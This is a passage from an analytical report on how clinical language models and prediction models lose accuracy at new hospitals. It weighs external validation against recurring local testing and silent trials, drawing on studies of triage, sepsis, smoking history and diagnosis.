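| Rahman and colleagues, readmission, all four hospitals | Later, new patients | AUC | 0.769 | 0.736 | – |
| Rahman and colleagues, readmission, Hospital 4 | Later, new patients | AUC | 0.709 | 0.512 | 0.572 |
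| Hasheminasab and colleagues, marking terms, GatorTron | Country, hospital, labellers | F1 | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| Hasheminasab and colleagues, answering questions, GatorTron | Country, hospital, labellers | ROUGE-L | 0.953 | 0.559 | 0.897 |
| Jiang and colleagues, readmission, Lang1 | City, period, severity of illness | AUC | 0.77 | 0.664 | 0.677 |
| Tang and colleagues, injury codes | Hospital, causes of injury | Accuracy | 0.897 | 0.713 | – |
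| Funnell and colleagues, drugs in death records, BioClinicalBERT | Later deaths, partly new places | F1 | 0.998 | 0.966 | – |
| Funnell and colleagues, drugs in death records, BERT | Later deaths, partly new places | F1 | 0.996 | 0.723 | – |
| *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI*, heart conditions | Campus, labeller | F1 | 0.85 | 0.78 | – |
| Davis and colleagues, sections of notes | Hospital, type of cancer | F1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | – |

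The average drop of some 16 points is meaningless, partly because a point is worth different amounts on different scales. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so Lang1's fall from 0.77 to 0.664 removed about 40% of its advantage over guessing. BioClinicalBERT lost only three points of F1, but its share of misclassified death records rose from 0.16% to 3.5%, about 22 times as high. The injury model lost 18 points of accuracy, and its error rate nearly tripled. Which of these two models did worse depends on whether the comparison uses points lost or the relative increase in errors.

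The in-house column also mixes different kinds of test, including a random split in New York, later patients in Chongqing, and other cancer departments in the note-sectioning study. A stricter in-house test tends to produce a smaller drop. If the Chongqing researchers had used a random split, their in-house score would probably have been higher and the drop larger, even with the same model tested at the Emergency Center.

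The new data range from the same four hospitals six months later to a cancer network on another continent. They range in size from 50 notes to thousands, so an average that counted each study once would give the 50 notes from San Francisco the same weight as 3,335 death records. Counting each model once would be worse, because the four models in Pakistan were all tested on the same notes.

The studies also don't cover a random sample of models. Selective publication may have hidden the worst failures, while a team that expected a large drop in a poorer country had a reason to measure it. These effects bias the average drop in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

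## How general-purpose models fare on real clinical data

Fine-tuned models score lower at new hospitals partly because they have learned one hospital's wording and one team's labels. General-purpose models have learned neither, and GPT-3.5, used without tuning, scored higher on Pakistani notes than on American ones. One could argue that such models need no external test. On this view, in-house scores are too high because developers fit models to the hospital that supplies the test notes. Nobody fits GPT-4o or Claude to a hospital, so every hospital's notes are outside data for them, and a good score at one hospital should hold at the next.

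If a hospital takes a general-purpose model off the shelf, writes one prompt without consulting its own notes and scores the answers, it has run an external test of that model, unless the notes were in the model's training text. Many teams instead tune the prompt and build software around the model, or they skip clinical notes and cite an exam score. Even when the test is external, scores can differ between hospitals because the patients, notes or labels differ.

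### Tuning a model without training it

*Using Open-Source Large Language Models to Identify Access to Germline Genetic Testing* (2025) describes a project in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national health system to identify which of 1,201 veterans with breast cancer had had access to genetic testing. Experts labelled the notes of 200 randomly chosen patients, and the team split these into development and test sets and tried various prompts and settings. The best model, Llama 3 70B, reached an F1 of 0.912 (95% confidence interval 0.853 to 0.971).

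The 0.912 is an in-house score, even though no model's weights changed, and the chosen prompt may not do as well at another health system.

The score is also less impressive than it looks, because 72% of the test patients had the target label. Answering "yes" for every patient would give a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84, which is higher than the scores of Llama 3 8B (0.811) and Llama 2 70B (0.644).

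Another VA study, *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes* (2025), used Flan-T5, an older open model from Google, without training it on VA notes. The team built the system for the VA's own decision support and did not expect it to be valid for notes from other record systems.

### Smoking histories in different health systems

The best evidence for the argument also comes from the VA. *Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* (2025) used notes from more than 100 VA sites and the Boston notes in MIMIC-III. One language model, which the abstract doesn't name, extracted smoking history in five tasks of varying difficulty. The researchers then rewrote the prompts to prevent the errors it had made. With the adapted prompt, the macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores) was 0.86 at the VA and 0.85 on the Boston notes.

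This is a good result across very different sources. But the adapted prompts generalised better than the unmodified ones, so the stable score depended on tuning. The researchers also needed to test at a second institution to learn that the score was stable.

The error analysis is more informative than the two scores. The researchers reviewed 2,955 notes with the model's answers and sorted the errors by hazard, a feature of the notes or the task that can cause a mistake. They then asked why a type of error was more frequent at one institution.

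Suppose a model misreads one in ten notes that contain a half-filled template. If 40% of notes at one hospital and 10% at another have such templates, template errors will affect 4% of notes at the first and 1% at the second, although the model handles templates equally well at both. Now suppose that 20% of notes at each hospital contain some other difficulty, and the model misreads 5% of these at one hospital and 15% at the other. Here the notes are equally hard at both hospitals, so the difference in error rates comes from the model's failure to generalise.

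The researchers found both patterns. Templated text caused more errors at the VA because VA notes contain more of it. The other pattern appeared when the task's rules conflicted with what the model had learned in general training. For example, a codebook might count a patient who quit last week as a current smoker, when most people would write "former smoker". Such conflicts were about as common at both institutions, but they caused more errors at the one whose notes had not been used to adapt the model.

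Institutions with nearly identical totals can therefore have different errors that need different remedies. The VA could fix its template errors by cleaning up the notes before they go to the model. Errors from conflicting rules need a clearer prompt, which has to be checked on notes it wasn't written for.

Smoking history is one of the easier things to extract from a note. Luo, Graber-Naidich and colleagues, in *Leveraging large language models to extract smoking history from clinical notes* (2025), tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash and report accuracy above 96%. Accuracy was 97.5% to 98.8% on outside notes from Sutter Health, a Californian health system.

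A general-purpose model can score lower on external data even if it hasn't been fine-tuned. *SmokeBERT*, a fine-tuned version of ClinicalBERT, extracts details such as how much a patient smoked and how long ago they quit. Its F1 fell from 0.97 on held-out notes to 0.86 on an external set of 3,191 sentences. A rule-based program and GPT-OSS 20B, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.88 to 0.90 in-house and 0.72 to 0.79 on the external set. GPT-OSS, which was not fine-tuned, therefore dropped by at least 0.09.

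All three systems' scores fell by similar amounts, so the external sentences were probably harder or labeled differently. The fine-tuned model lost 11 points but still scored at least 7 points higher than GPT-OSS. A hospital that chose the general-purpose model because it expected no drop would have chosen the lower-scoring model.

### One prompt at two Maryland health systems

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) came close to a pure test of the argument. People who have recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility are more likely to carry drug-resistant bacteria, so hospitals want to screen them on arrival. The researchers wrote one prompt, without refining it on any notes, and gave it to GPT-4 Turbo at the 12-hospital University of Maryland Medical System and at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore,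 where all the patients studied had been in intensive care. They then revised the prompt after studying the errors at Maryland and tested the new version only at Hopkins.

| | Maryland, original prompt | Hopkins, original prompt | Hopkins, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1,017 | 1,067 | 1,067 |
| Recent residents, according to human reviewers | 76 (7.5%) | 48 (4.5%) | 48 (4.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 96% | 94% |
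| Specificity | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| Precision | 78% | 40% | 52% |

Precision fell by 38 points, or nearly half, from Maryland to Hopkins, even though nobody had tuned the prompt to either system. About 11 of those points are explained by the lower share of residents at Hopkins, where Maryland's error rates would have given a precision of about 67%. The other 27 points came from false positives, which rose from about 2% to 7% of the patients whom reviewers had marked as non-residents.

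Most of this apparent failure to generalise came from errors in the labels. After running the revised prompt, the researchers reread every Hopkins note on which the model and the human reviewer disagreed. The model was right in 35 of the 41 apparent false positives and two of the three apparent misses. The Hopkins reviewers had missed more than four in ten of the recent residents now known. With those labels corrected, precision would be 93% (80 of 86), and the share of recent residents at Hopkins would be 7.6%, almost the same as at Maryland.

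If the original prompt also flagged those 35 patients, its precision at Hopkins was about 70% instead of 40%. Faulty reference labels at Hopkins would then explain most of the drop. At Maryland, two reviewers had first labelled the same 50 notes and reached a kappa of 0.85, whereas at Hopkins five people each labelled their notes alone.

Goodman and colleagues rightly did not adjust their published scores. They reread only the notes on which the model and the reviewer disagreed, so corrections could only raise the model's score, and they missed any notes that both got wrong. A fair correction would also require rereading a random sample of the notes on which the two agreed.

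The two sites ran different releases of GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-0125-preview at Maryland and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 at Hopkins), so the model changed along with the hospital. OpenAI's safety filters also blocked three of the Maryland notes because they mentioned violence or self-harm. That is only three in a thousand, but the same filter could block a large share of notes at a psychiatric hospital.

The revised prompt is a good example of proper prompt tuning because the team learned from one health system's errors and measured the benefit at another. Most of the Maryland errors that shared a theme were about definitions, such as whether a retirement community counts as long-term care, so the lesson was easy to apply elsewhere.

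### Exam scores in place of in-house scores

Flattering scores for general-purpose models usually come from exams. OpenEvidence makes software that answers clinicians' medical questions. Its Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

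Unlike a patient's record, an exam question lists the right answer among its options. MedQA's questions have also been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. A perfect score means that the model matched the answer key on every question, including any where the key is wrong. That doesn't prove that Darwin was trained on the key, but MedQA can no longer distinguish a perfect model from one that memorised the answers.

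Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* (2026) announces the journal publication of *BRIDGE*, a benchmark of real clinical text. It reports that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but "only 44.8%" on BRIDGE.

The two scores are on different scales. The exam score is the share of questions answered correctly. The BRIDGE score is an average over 87 tasks, each with its own measure, so 44.8 doesn't mean the model got 44.8% of anything right. Some of those tasks require marking phrases exactly as the labellers did, and a careful doctor would lose points on them too. Exams probably do overstate clinical ability, but the 47-point gap doesn't measure by how much.

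### What BRIDGE measured

The 87 tasks in BRIDGE come from 59 datasets and include triage, diagnosis, extracting facts, writing summaries and assigning billing codes. Thirty-five are in English, 16 in Chinese, 14 in Spanish, five in Japanese, four each in German and Russian, and three each in French, Norwegian and Portuguese. Nineteen tasks use online consultations between patients and doctors, and the other 68 use hospital notes or clinical case reports. Doctors write case reports for publication, so the reports are tidier than a typical note and more likely to be in a model's training text.

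The researchers tested 95 models in three ways: with instructions alone, with a request to reason step by step, and with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the overall scores for some of these models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Instructions alone | Five examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 53.4 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 | 8.4 |
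| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 | 11.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.8 | 52.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.7 | 24.4 | 11.7 |

The 44.8 reported in the announcement is the best score with instructions alone. With five examples, the best score was 55.5, and 91 of the 95 models improved. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly improved only 11 models.

The examples were chosen at random, so the gains from them don't depend on careful selection. They show the model what the labellers wanted, which it couldn't work out from medical knowledge alone, such as how much of a phrase to mark or which categories exist. Moving to a newer release of the same model helped much less, with Llama 3.3 70B beating Llama 3.1 70B by only 0.8 points.

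BRIDGE's scores of 55.5 with five examples in the prompt and 44.8 without them suggest that general-purpose models can still learn from local data. A hospital that adds five of its own labelled notes to the prompt will probably get better answers, but it will also tune the system to its own labellers. If the examples in BRIDGE come from the same datasets as the test items, 55.5 is an in-house score and 44.8 is closer to an external one. The design can't show how well the same five examples would work on another hospital's notes, which is the situation many hospitals would face with a vendor's ready-made prompt.

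Scores varied widely between languages, specialties and types of task. Comparing languages requires care because each has its own tasks. A low score in Norwegian, which has three tasks, could mean that the model reads Norwegian badly or that those three tasks are hard. Translating the same notes into several languages would separate these two explanations.

BRIDGE supports part of the case for general-purpose models, because extra medical training brought little benefit. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, against 29.0 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Me-LLaMA-70B, which showed signs of having seen one of the test sets, reached only 32.3. MedGemma scored 0.9 points higher than the Gemma model of the same size, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, tied with GPT-4o, so a hospital can get results at that level without sending its notes to a company. It can also keep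 using the version it tested.

### Triage in Germany and Greece

Triage nurses and doctors decide how urgently each emergency patient needs care. Many use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for patients in immediate danger to 5 for the least urgent. Researchers usually compare a model's level with the staff's using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

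Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, tested models on data from all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models' agreement with the nurses on triage ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the triage rules step by step reached 0.75, which is close to reported agreement between human triage staff. The researchers conclude that this prompting mattered more than the choice or size of model.

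That conclusion complicates the argument for general-purpose models. If the prompt matters more than the model, testing the model alone is of little use, and the hospital needs to test the prompt. The 0.75 result comes from one hospital.

The models were also overconfident, with an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 10 to 36 percentage points. Their agreement with staff on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or the urgent care practice next door never exceeded a kappa of 0.30. When the researchers repeated the test, answers varied substantially in 23% of cases. In the long-term care study, GPT-4 Turbo's answers barely changed over five daily runs (kappa 0.98), but that task was a yes-or-no question about something written in the note. Triage requires a judgement on a five-point scale, and many patients are near a boundary.

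*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) tested newer models on 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed most closely with the doctors, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47 and the same triage level in 61.7% of cases. GPT-5 Instant's kappa was below 0.2.

The Greek figure is far lower than the best German one, but the studies differ in country, models, prompts and triage staff, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. A hospital in a third country could get a result anywhere between the two, or a worse one.

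Both figures compare the models with a quick judgement by a nurse or doctor, so neither measures how often the models were right. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026) describes the nurses' first assessments in MIMIC's emergency records as prone to mistakes, and treats a Korean dataset as more reliable because a panel of experts agreed on its triage levels afterwards. The models may have been more accurate than staff in some of the German and Greek cases where the two disagreed. Checking this would require an expert panel or data on what happened to the patients.

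### Counting patients in a table

In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (2026), Klang, Sorin and colleagues gave models a much simpler job. They drew 50,000 emergency visits from 2024 at Mount Sinai's seven New York hospitals and cut them into tables of 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. One task was to count the rows that met a single condition, such as arrival by ambulance. The other was to count the rows that met several conditions, including at least one exclusion.

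The researchers first asked the models for a direct answer, then for step-by-step reasoning. For the second task, they also asked the models to write a short Python program, which they ran on the table. The last column below shows how often each model's program was in an unusable format.

| Model | Counting, direct | Counting, step by step | Filtering, direct | Filtering, step by step | Unusable programs |
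|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 68.6% | 77.6% | 49.4% | 77.4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% | 85.8% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.0% | 72.3% | 35.2% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.1% | 42.4% | 21.9% | 35.8% | 0% |

Table length affected accuracy most. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o was right about 95% of the time on the smallest tables but less than 60% of the time on the largest, which had only 25 patients. Extra columns reduced accuracy only slightly.

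When the models wrote programs, GPT-4o and both Qwen models were almost perfect. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen went from about a third of answers right to nearly all. Each model had only 50 attempts, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 93%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

Llama 3.3 70B was the best model at filtering by reasoning but failed almost completely when asked to write a program, because it didn't return its code in the format that the researchers' software expected. A programmer could probably fix this in an afternoon, but until then, a hospital that chose Llama for its reasoning score and used it to write programs with that software would get almost no usable results. Distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning, also produced unusable programs in 34% to 50% of attempts.

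Adding up rows is as difficult at other hospitals as at Mount Sinai, so these failures are weak evidence of differences between hospitals. They do contradict the idea that a general-purpose model that does well on medical questions can be trusted with a hospital's other work. A licensing exam would not have revealed the problem. The tables were also cleaner than most, because the researchers had removed records with missing data.

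The models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the accuracy of the whole system depended on how the model's output reached the program that ran it, and that lesson about software is likely to last.

### Diagnosis with a memory of past patients

In 2024 a group in Munich built MIMIC-CDM, a test of diagnosis based on 2,400 real patients from the Boston data. Each had abdominal pain caused by appendicitis or by inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or pouches in the colon. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, an account by one of the test's creators, gives the results for Llama 2 and models derived from it. Given all the information, doctors were right 89% of the time and the best model 73%. When the model had to request examinations and tests itself, it was right 54.9% of the time.

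Those models are several generations old, and their instability is the more interesting finding. Their accuracy changed a lot when the same results came in a different order. Asking for a "primary" instead of a "final" diagnosis raised accuracy for some diseases and lowered it for others. Two hospitals that lay out their records differently could therefore get different accuracy from the same model.

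*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, a newer system in which a general-purpose model starts from the patient's history, requests tests one at a time and can look up guidelines. After each training case, the model writes a short memo on how the patient presented, which tests were worth ordering and how to reach the diagnosis. The system stores these memos and retrieves the relevant ones for later patients, without changing the model's weights.

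On 80 patients whom doctors had also diagnosed, DxEvolve with the best models was right 90.4% of the time and the doctors 88.8%. The difference is little more than one patient, so this is a tie. DxEvolve's score is still far above the 2024 result of 54.9%, though it was measured on fewer patients. The doctors had all the information at once, while DxEvolve had to request it. The patients' histories probably come from discharge summaries, so hindsight may have helped both.

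DxEvolve is also a general-purpose model fitted to one hospital, because its memory consisted of memos on 2,000 Boston patients. Ren and colleagues tested it on 293 patients at the Chinese PLA General Hospital, first using English translations of the records and then the original Chinese. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the standard MIMIC-CDM method, and over DxEvolve with its memory switched off.

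| Test patients | Gain over the standard method | Gain from the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, held out | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| China, diagnoses that the memory covers | 10.2% | 5% |
| China, diagnoses that the memory does not cover | 17.1% | 4.5% |
| China, records in Chinese | 11.9% | 6.3% |

The gains over the standard method reported in the paper's abstract look as good in China as in Boston. The last column is a better measure of what the system had learned from past patients, and that gain was a third to a half smaller in China. Some of what the system learned from the memos was apparently specific to Boston.

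The rest of the memory's benefit does seem to be general, since it helped about as much with liver abscesses and urinary infections, which no memo covered, as with the diagnoses the memos did cover. With so few patients, the differences between the three Chinese results could easily be chance. Overall accuracy in China was comparable to that in Boston, but accuracy fell for appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation and rose for pancreatitis. A hospital that sees mostly appendicitis would therefore have had worse results than the overall figure suggests.

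DxEvolve was tested only on patients known to have one of a few diagnoses. Emergency doctors also see patients whose abdominal pain has one of dozens of other causes, and many for whom no cause is found.

### The newest models

Most published tests on real records cover models that are a year or more out of date. Goodman and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo in August and September 2024 and published in May 2025. The Greek study included patients who arrived up to July 2025 and was published in February 2026. Hospitals have to get approval, run the model in a secure system and label the notes, and by the time they finish, companies have released several new models. A few studies are more current, such as Stinard's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on Boston patients and a study that used GPT-5.4 to sort stroke registry entries.

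Testing on invented cases is much quicker than testing on real clinical data. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Kimi 3.0 and two other models on 50 vignettes written in Chinese, covering ten categories of urological emergency. The vignettes include borderline cases and misleading clues, which make the set harder than a typical exam. But every vignette has an answer its writers chose in advance, and with only 50 cases, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

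Better models will probably remove some of the failures described here. Current models can probably count 25 rows correctly, or write a program that does. Other failures don't depend on ability. A model can't know whether a hospital counts a retirement community as long-term care until somebody tells it, and it will disagree with the triage staff wherever their habits differ from the written rules. Even a perfect model would have been marked wrong on the 35 patients the Hopkins reviewers missed.

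## Whether one external test is enough

A hospital that read only one outside test of the first Epic Sepsis Model could have concluded that the model was worse than guessing or that it was very good, depending on which one it read. Several researchers have concluded more generally that a single external validation proves little. Some want hospitals to rely instead on repeated tests on their own patients.

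### The case against a single test

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good result describes one place and one period, so nobody can call a model permanently "validated". They reason that hospitals have different patients, that their staff measure and record things differently, and that both patients and records change over time. Their examples are mostly models that estimate risk from tables of data or read images, not language models.

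Patients differ even between hospitals that apply the same entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model had a higher AUC at the cancer centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93).

A model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays reached an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, weight, pain and similar factors, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The model had apparently learned how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures.

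EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, became less accurate over time in estimating how many patients would die. Researchers compared its predictions with outcomes for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so rechecking only the AUC would not have revealed that the model was predicting nearly three times as many deaths as occurred.

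These premises probably hold for language models too, since ClinicLLM's scores varied widely between hospitals in a single health system. But the argument proves only that a pass doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, so a pass may still be useful evidence. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied hospitals would be "important and reassuring". Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) point out in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that randomised drug trials don't guarantee that their results will hold elsewhere either. It is more useful to ask how much each test narrows the range of scores to expect at the next hospital.

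### What the next hospital can expect

Suppose a model's AUC averages 0.75 across many hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the AUCs are normally distributed, the model has a 95% chance of scoring between about 0.65 and 0.85 at a new hospital, and it will score below 0.70 at about one hospital in six. If the vendor sells the model to 20 hospitals, it will probably score below 0.70 at about three of them, and the chance that this happens at none of them is only 3%.

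Now suppose the vendor has tested the model only at hospital B, where it scored 0.80. The difference between the scores of two randomly chosen hospitals has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.07. Without other information, hospital C can expect a score within 0.14 of B's, from 0.66 to 0.94. Even this range assumes we know how much scores vary between hospitals, which a single test can't measure.

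The table shows how the range narrows with more hospitals, if the tests happen to give the same mean and standard deviation each time.

| Hospitals tested | 95% range for the next hospital's AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 0.65 to 0.85 |

Three hospitals are still too few to say anything useful about a fourth, but going from five to ten helps a good deal. The real ranges would be wider, because each hospital's score is estimated from a limited number of patients.

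Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which researchers tested a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval for a new group of 0.63 to 0.87. The predicted number of deaths was even less reliable, since actual deaths in a new group could range from 23% to 189% of the prediction.

Some authors declare a model validated if the confidence interval for its AUC at a new hospital includes the developer's AUC, or if the new AUC is above 0.7 or 0.8. Van Calster and colleagues say that such rules have no scientific basis. The confidence interval rule also favors poor studies, since a smaller test has a wider interval and passes more easily. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods paper, warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean that a model is approved for clinical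 use.

Van Calster and colleagues also question some journals' requirement that a paper introducing a model include an external validation. A team that needs one good outside result to get published may report results from the hospital where the model did well and leave out the others.

### Testing at every hospital, again and again

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and retest it at intervals. They say that researchers often pick external datasets because the data are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will be used on. They also doubt that getting the same score everywhere is a sensible goal. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to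 know how, given how much the patients and the care differ.

Futoma and colleagues make a similar point with an invented example. Hospital A builds a model that flags patients at risk of a contagious bowel infection, and a prospective study finds that it helps to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results because it lacks A's programme for controlling antibiotic use. They argue that A should keep using the model. In their view, any model in clinical use must at least work on later patients at the same hospital, but designing a model to work everywhere often makes it mediocre at each site. In an intensive-care study, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, simpler models trained only on local data often beat complex ones trained elsewhere, which partly supports their argument.

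The example is convincing about hospital A, but hospital B adopted the model after hearing of A's success, without testing it on its own patients. A check on B's past patients would probably have revealed the problem before any nurse saw an alert.

The two sides draw opposite lessons from Epic's sepsis model. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) subtitled their commentary on it "The Importance of External Validation". Youssef and colleagues cite the same commentary and note that Epic responded by tuning the model to each hospital, which they see as a move away from one universal model. Both readings are fair, since an external test found the fault and local tuning was part of the repair.

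### Where local testing falls short

A small hospital may not have enough patients for an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that one needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. Suppose a hospital admits 3,000 adults a year and 2% of them develop sepsis. At 60 cases a year, it would need 20 to 40 months to collect enough, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. A quarterly test would include only about 15 cases, which is too few to be useful, because a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of 20 points either way.

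Results from other hospitals help when local cases are few. After seven months the hospital has about 36 cases. If its local AUC is 0.65 with a standard error of 0.05, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. If earlier tests elsewhere had a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation between hospitals of 0.05, the two sources deserve equal weight, and the best estimate becomes 0.70, with a range of 0.63 to 0.77. This works only if the hospital resembles the ones already tested. Still, a small hospital needs external validation more than a large one does, because it can learn so little from its own patients.

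A hospital that tunes a model on local data can't use the same data to test it. Youssef and colleagues suggest running the model silently at first, then fine-tuning it on the patient data collected during that time. The hospital then needs data from later patients to test the tuned model, and new data again after each adjustment.

A hospital also needs evidence before it buys. If it is comparing six products, it can't connect all six to its record system and wait for results, so it has to narrow the list using tests done elsewhere. Places with little data are worse off, because developers leave them out when building models and these places have the least data for their own tests. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that repeatedly leaving out data-poor regions may worsen global health inequity.

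Finally, a hospital that tests only on its own patients may never learn what its model relies on. The X-ray model would probably have kept its good score until the hospital replaced its scanners. Repeated local tests would have caught the drop only after it had affected patients. An outside test might have exposed the weakness earlier. Futoma and colleagues want developers to check whether a model is right for the right reasons. They describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did survive more often, but because they received more intensive care.

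The disagreement is narrower than the title of Youssef and colleagues' article suggests. A hospital's first local test of a vendor's model is itself an external test, and Youssef and colleagues call their proposal a better use of the idea behind external validation. The amount of testing should depend on where the model will run, as *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends. A hospital that builds a tool for itself can start by testing it on its own later patients. A vendor that sells to 50 hospitals should publish results from at least five or ten varied ones, including how much the results differ between hospitals, and each buyer should still run its own check.

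### Silent runs on live patients

A test on past records is cheap and can rule out a bad model in a few weeks. But the notes in those records are finished, and in live use the model may have to read a note that the doctor is still writing. A silent run, in which the model processes live records but clinicians don't see its output, shows whether unfinished notes make it less accurate.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis warning system at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. An older model scores each patient every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other coded data. The system raises an alert if the score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, a language model (Mixtral 8x7B, now several generations old) reads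 the notes for signs of sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it. The system then ranks the 19 conditions by likelihood and raises an alert if severe sepsis is in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

| | Past records, October to December 2023 | Silent run, May to mid-June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Precision | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| F1 | 61.0% | 63.9% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.0087 | 0.0086 |

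Performance held up on live data, even though some notes were incomplete. The silent run included 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis, so the margin of error on recall is about plus or minus eight percentage points. Both tests took place at the same two hospitals, so they don't show how the model would perform at other hospitals.

The level of the scores is less certain than their stability. The study included only patients whom the older model had scored above 0.5 at least once, so patients with sepsis who never scored that high don't count as misses. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first. Nurses would receive the alert in either case, so the precision they experience could be well below 58%. A silent run is a good opportunity to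 count every alert nurses would have seen.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by Lana Tikhomirov at Adelaide University, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, precision and recall, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic. Nobody has issued formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, a co-author who leads a project to write some, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

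### Accuracy is not benefit

A silent run can't show whether patients do better, because nobody acts on the output. An accurate sepsis alert doesn't help if doctors have already started antibiotics or nurses have learned to dismiss it. Tools that write text can also fail to help. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a pilot of automatic drafts for replies to patients' messages that found no measurable reduction in workload.

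Finding out whether a model helps patients requires comparing it with usual care, preferably in a randomised trial. McKinney and colleagues describe trials that randomise clinicians or whole institutions. They also describe a dilemma over what to measure, because deaths matter most but have many causes, while a measure such as time to first antibiotic is easier to link to the model but matters less.

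After the two departments began using the older San Diego model, which had no language model, deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms. The model was introduced as part of a quality improvement initiative, not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Shashikumar and colleagues do not claim that the new version saves lives, and they call for further studies.

Such evidence is rare for language models and for medical AI in general. HealthDay (2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, researchers found only three that had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness and 2.5% that were linked to a registered prospective trial.

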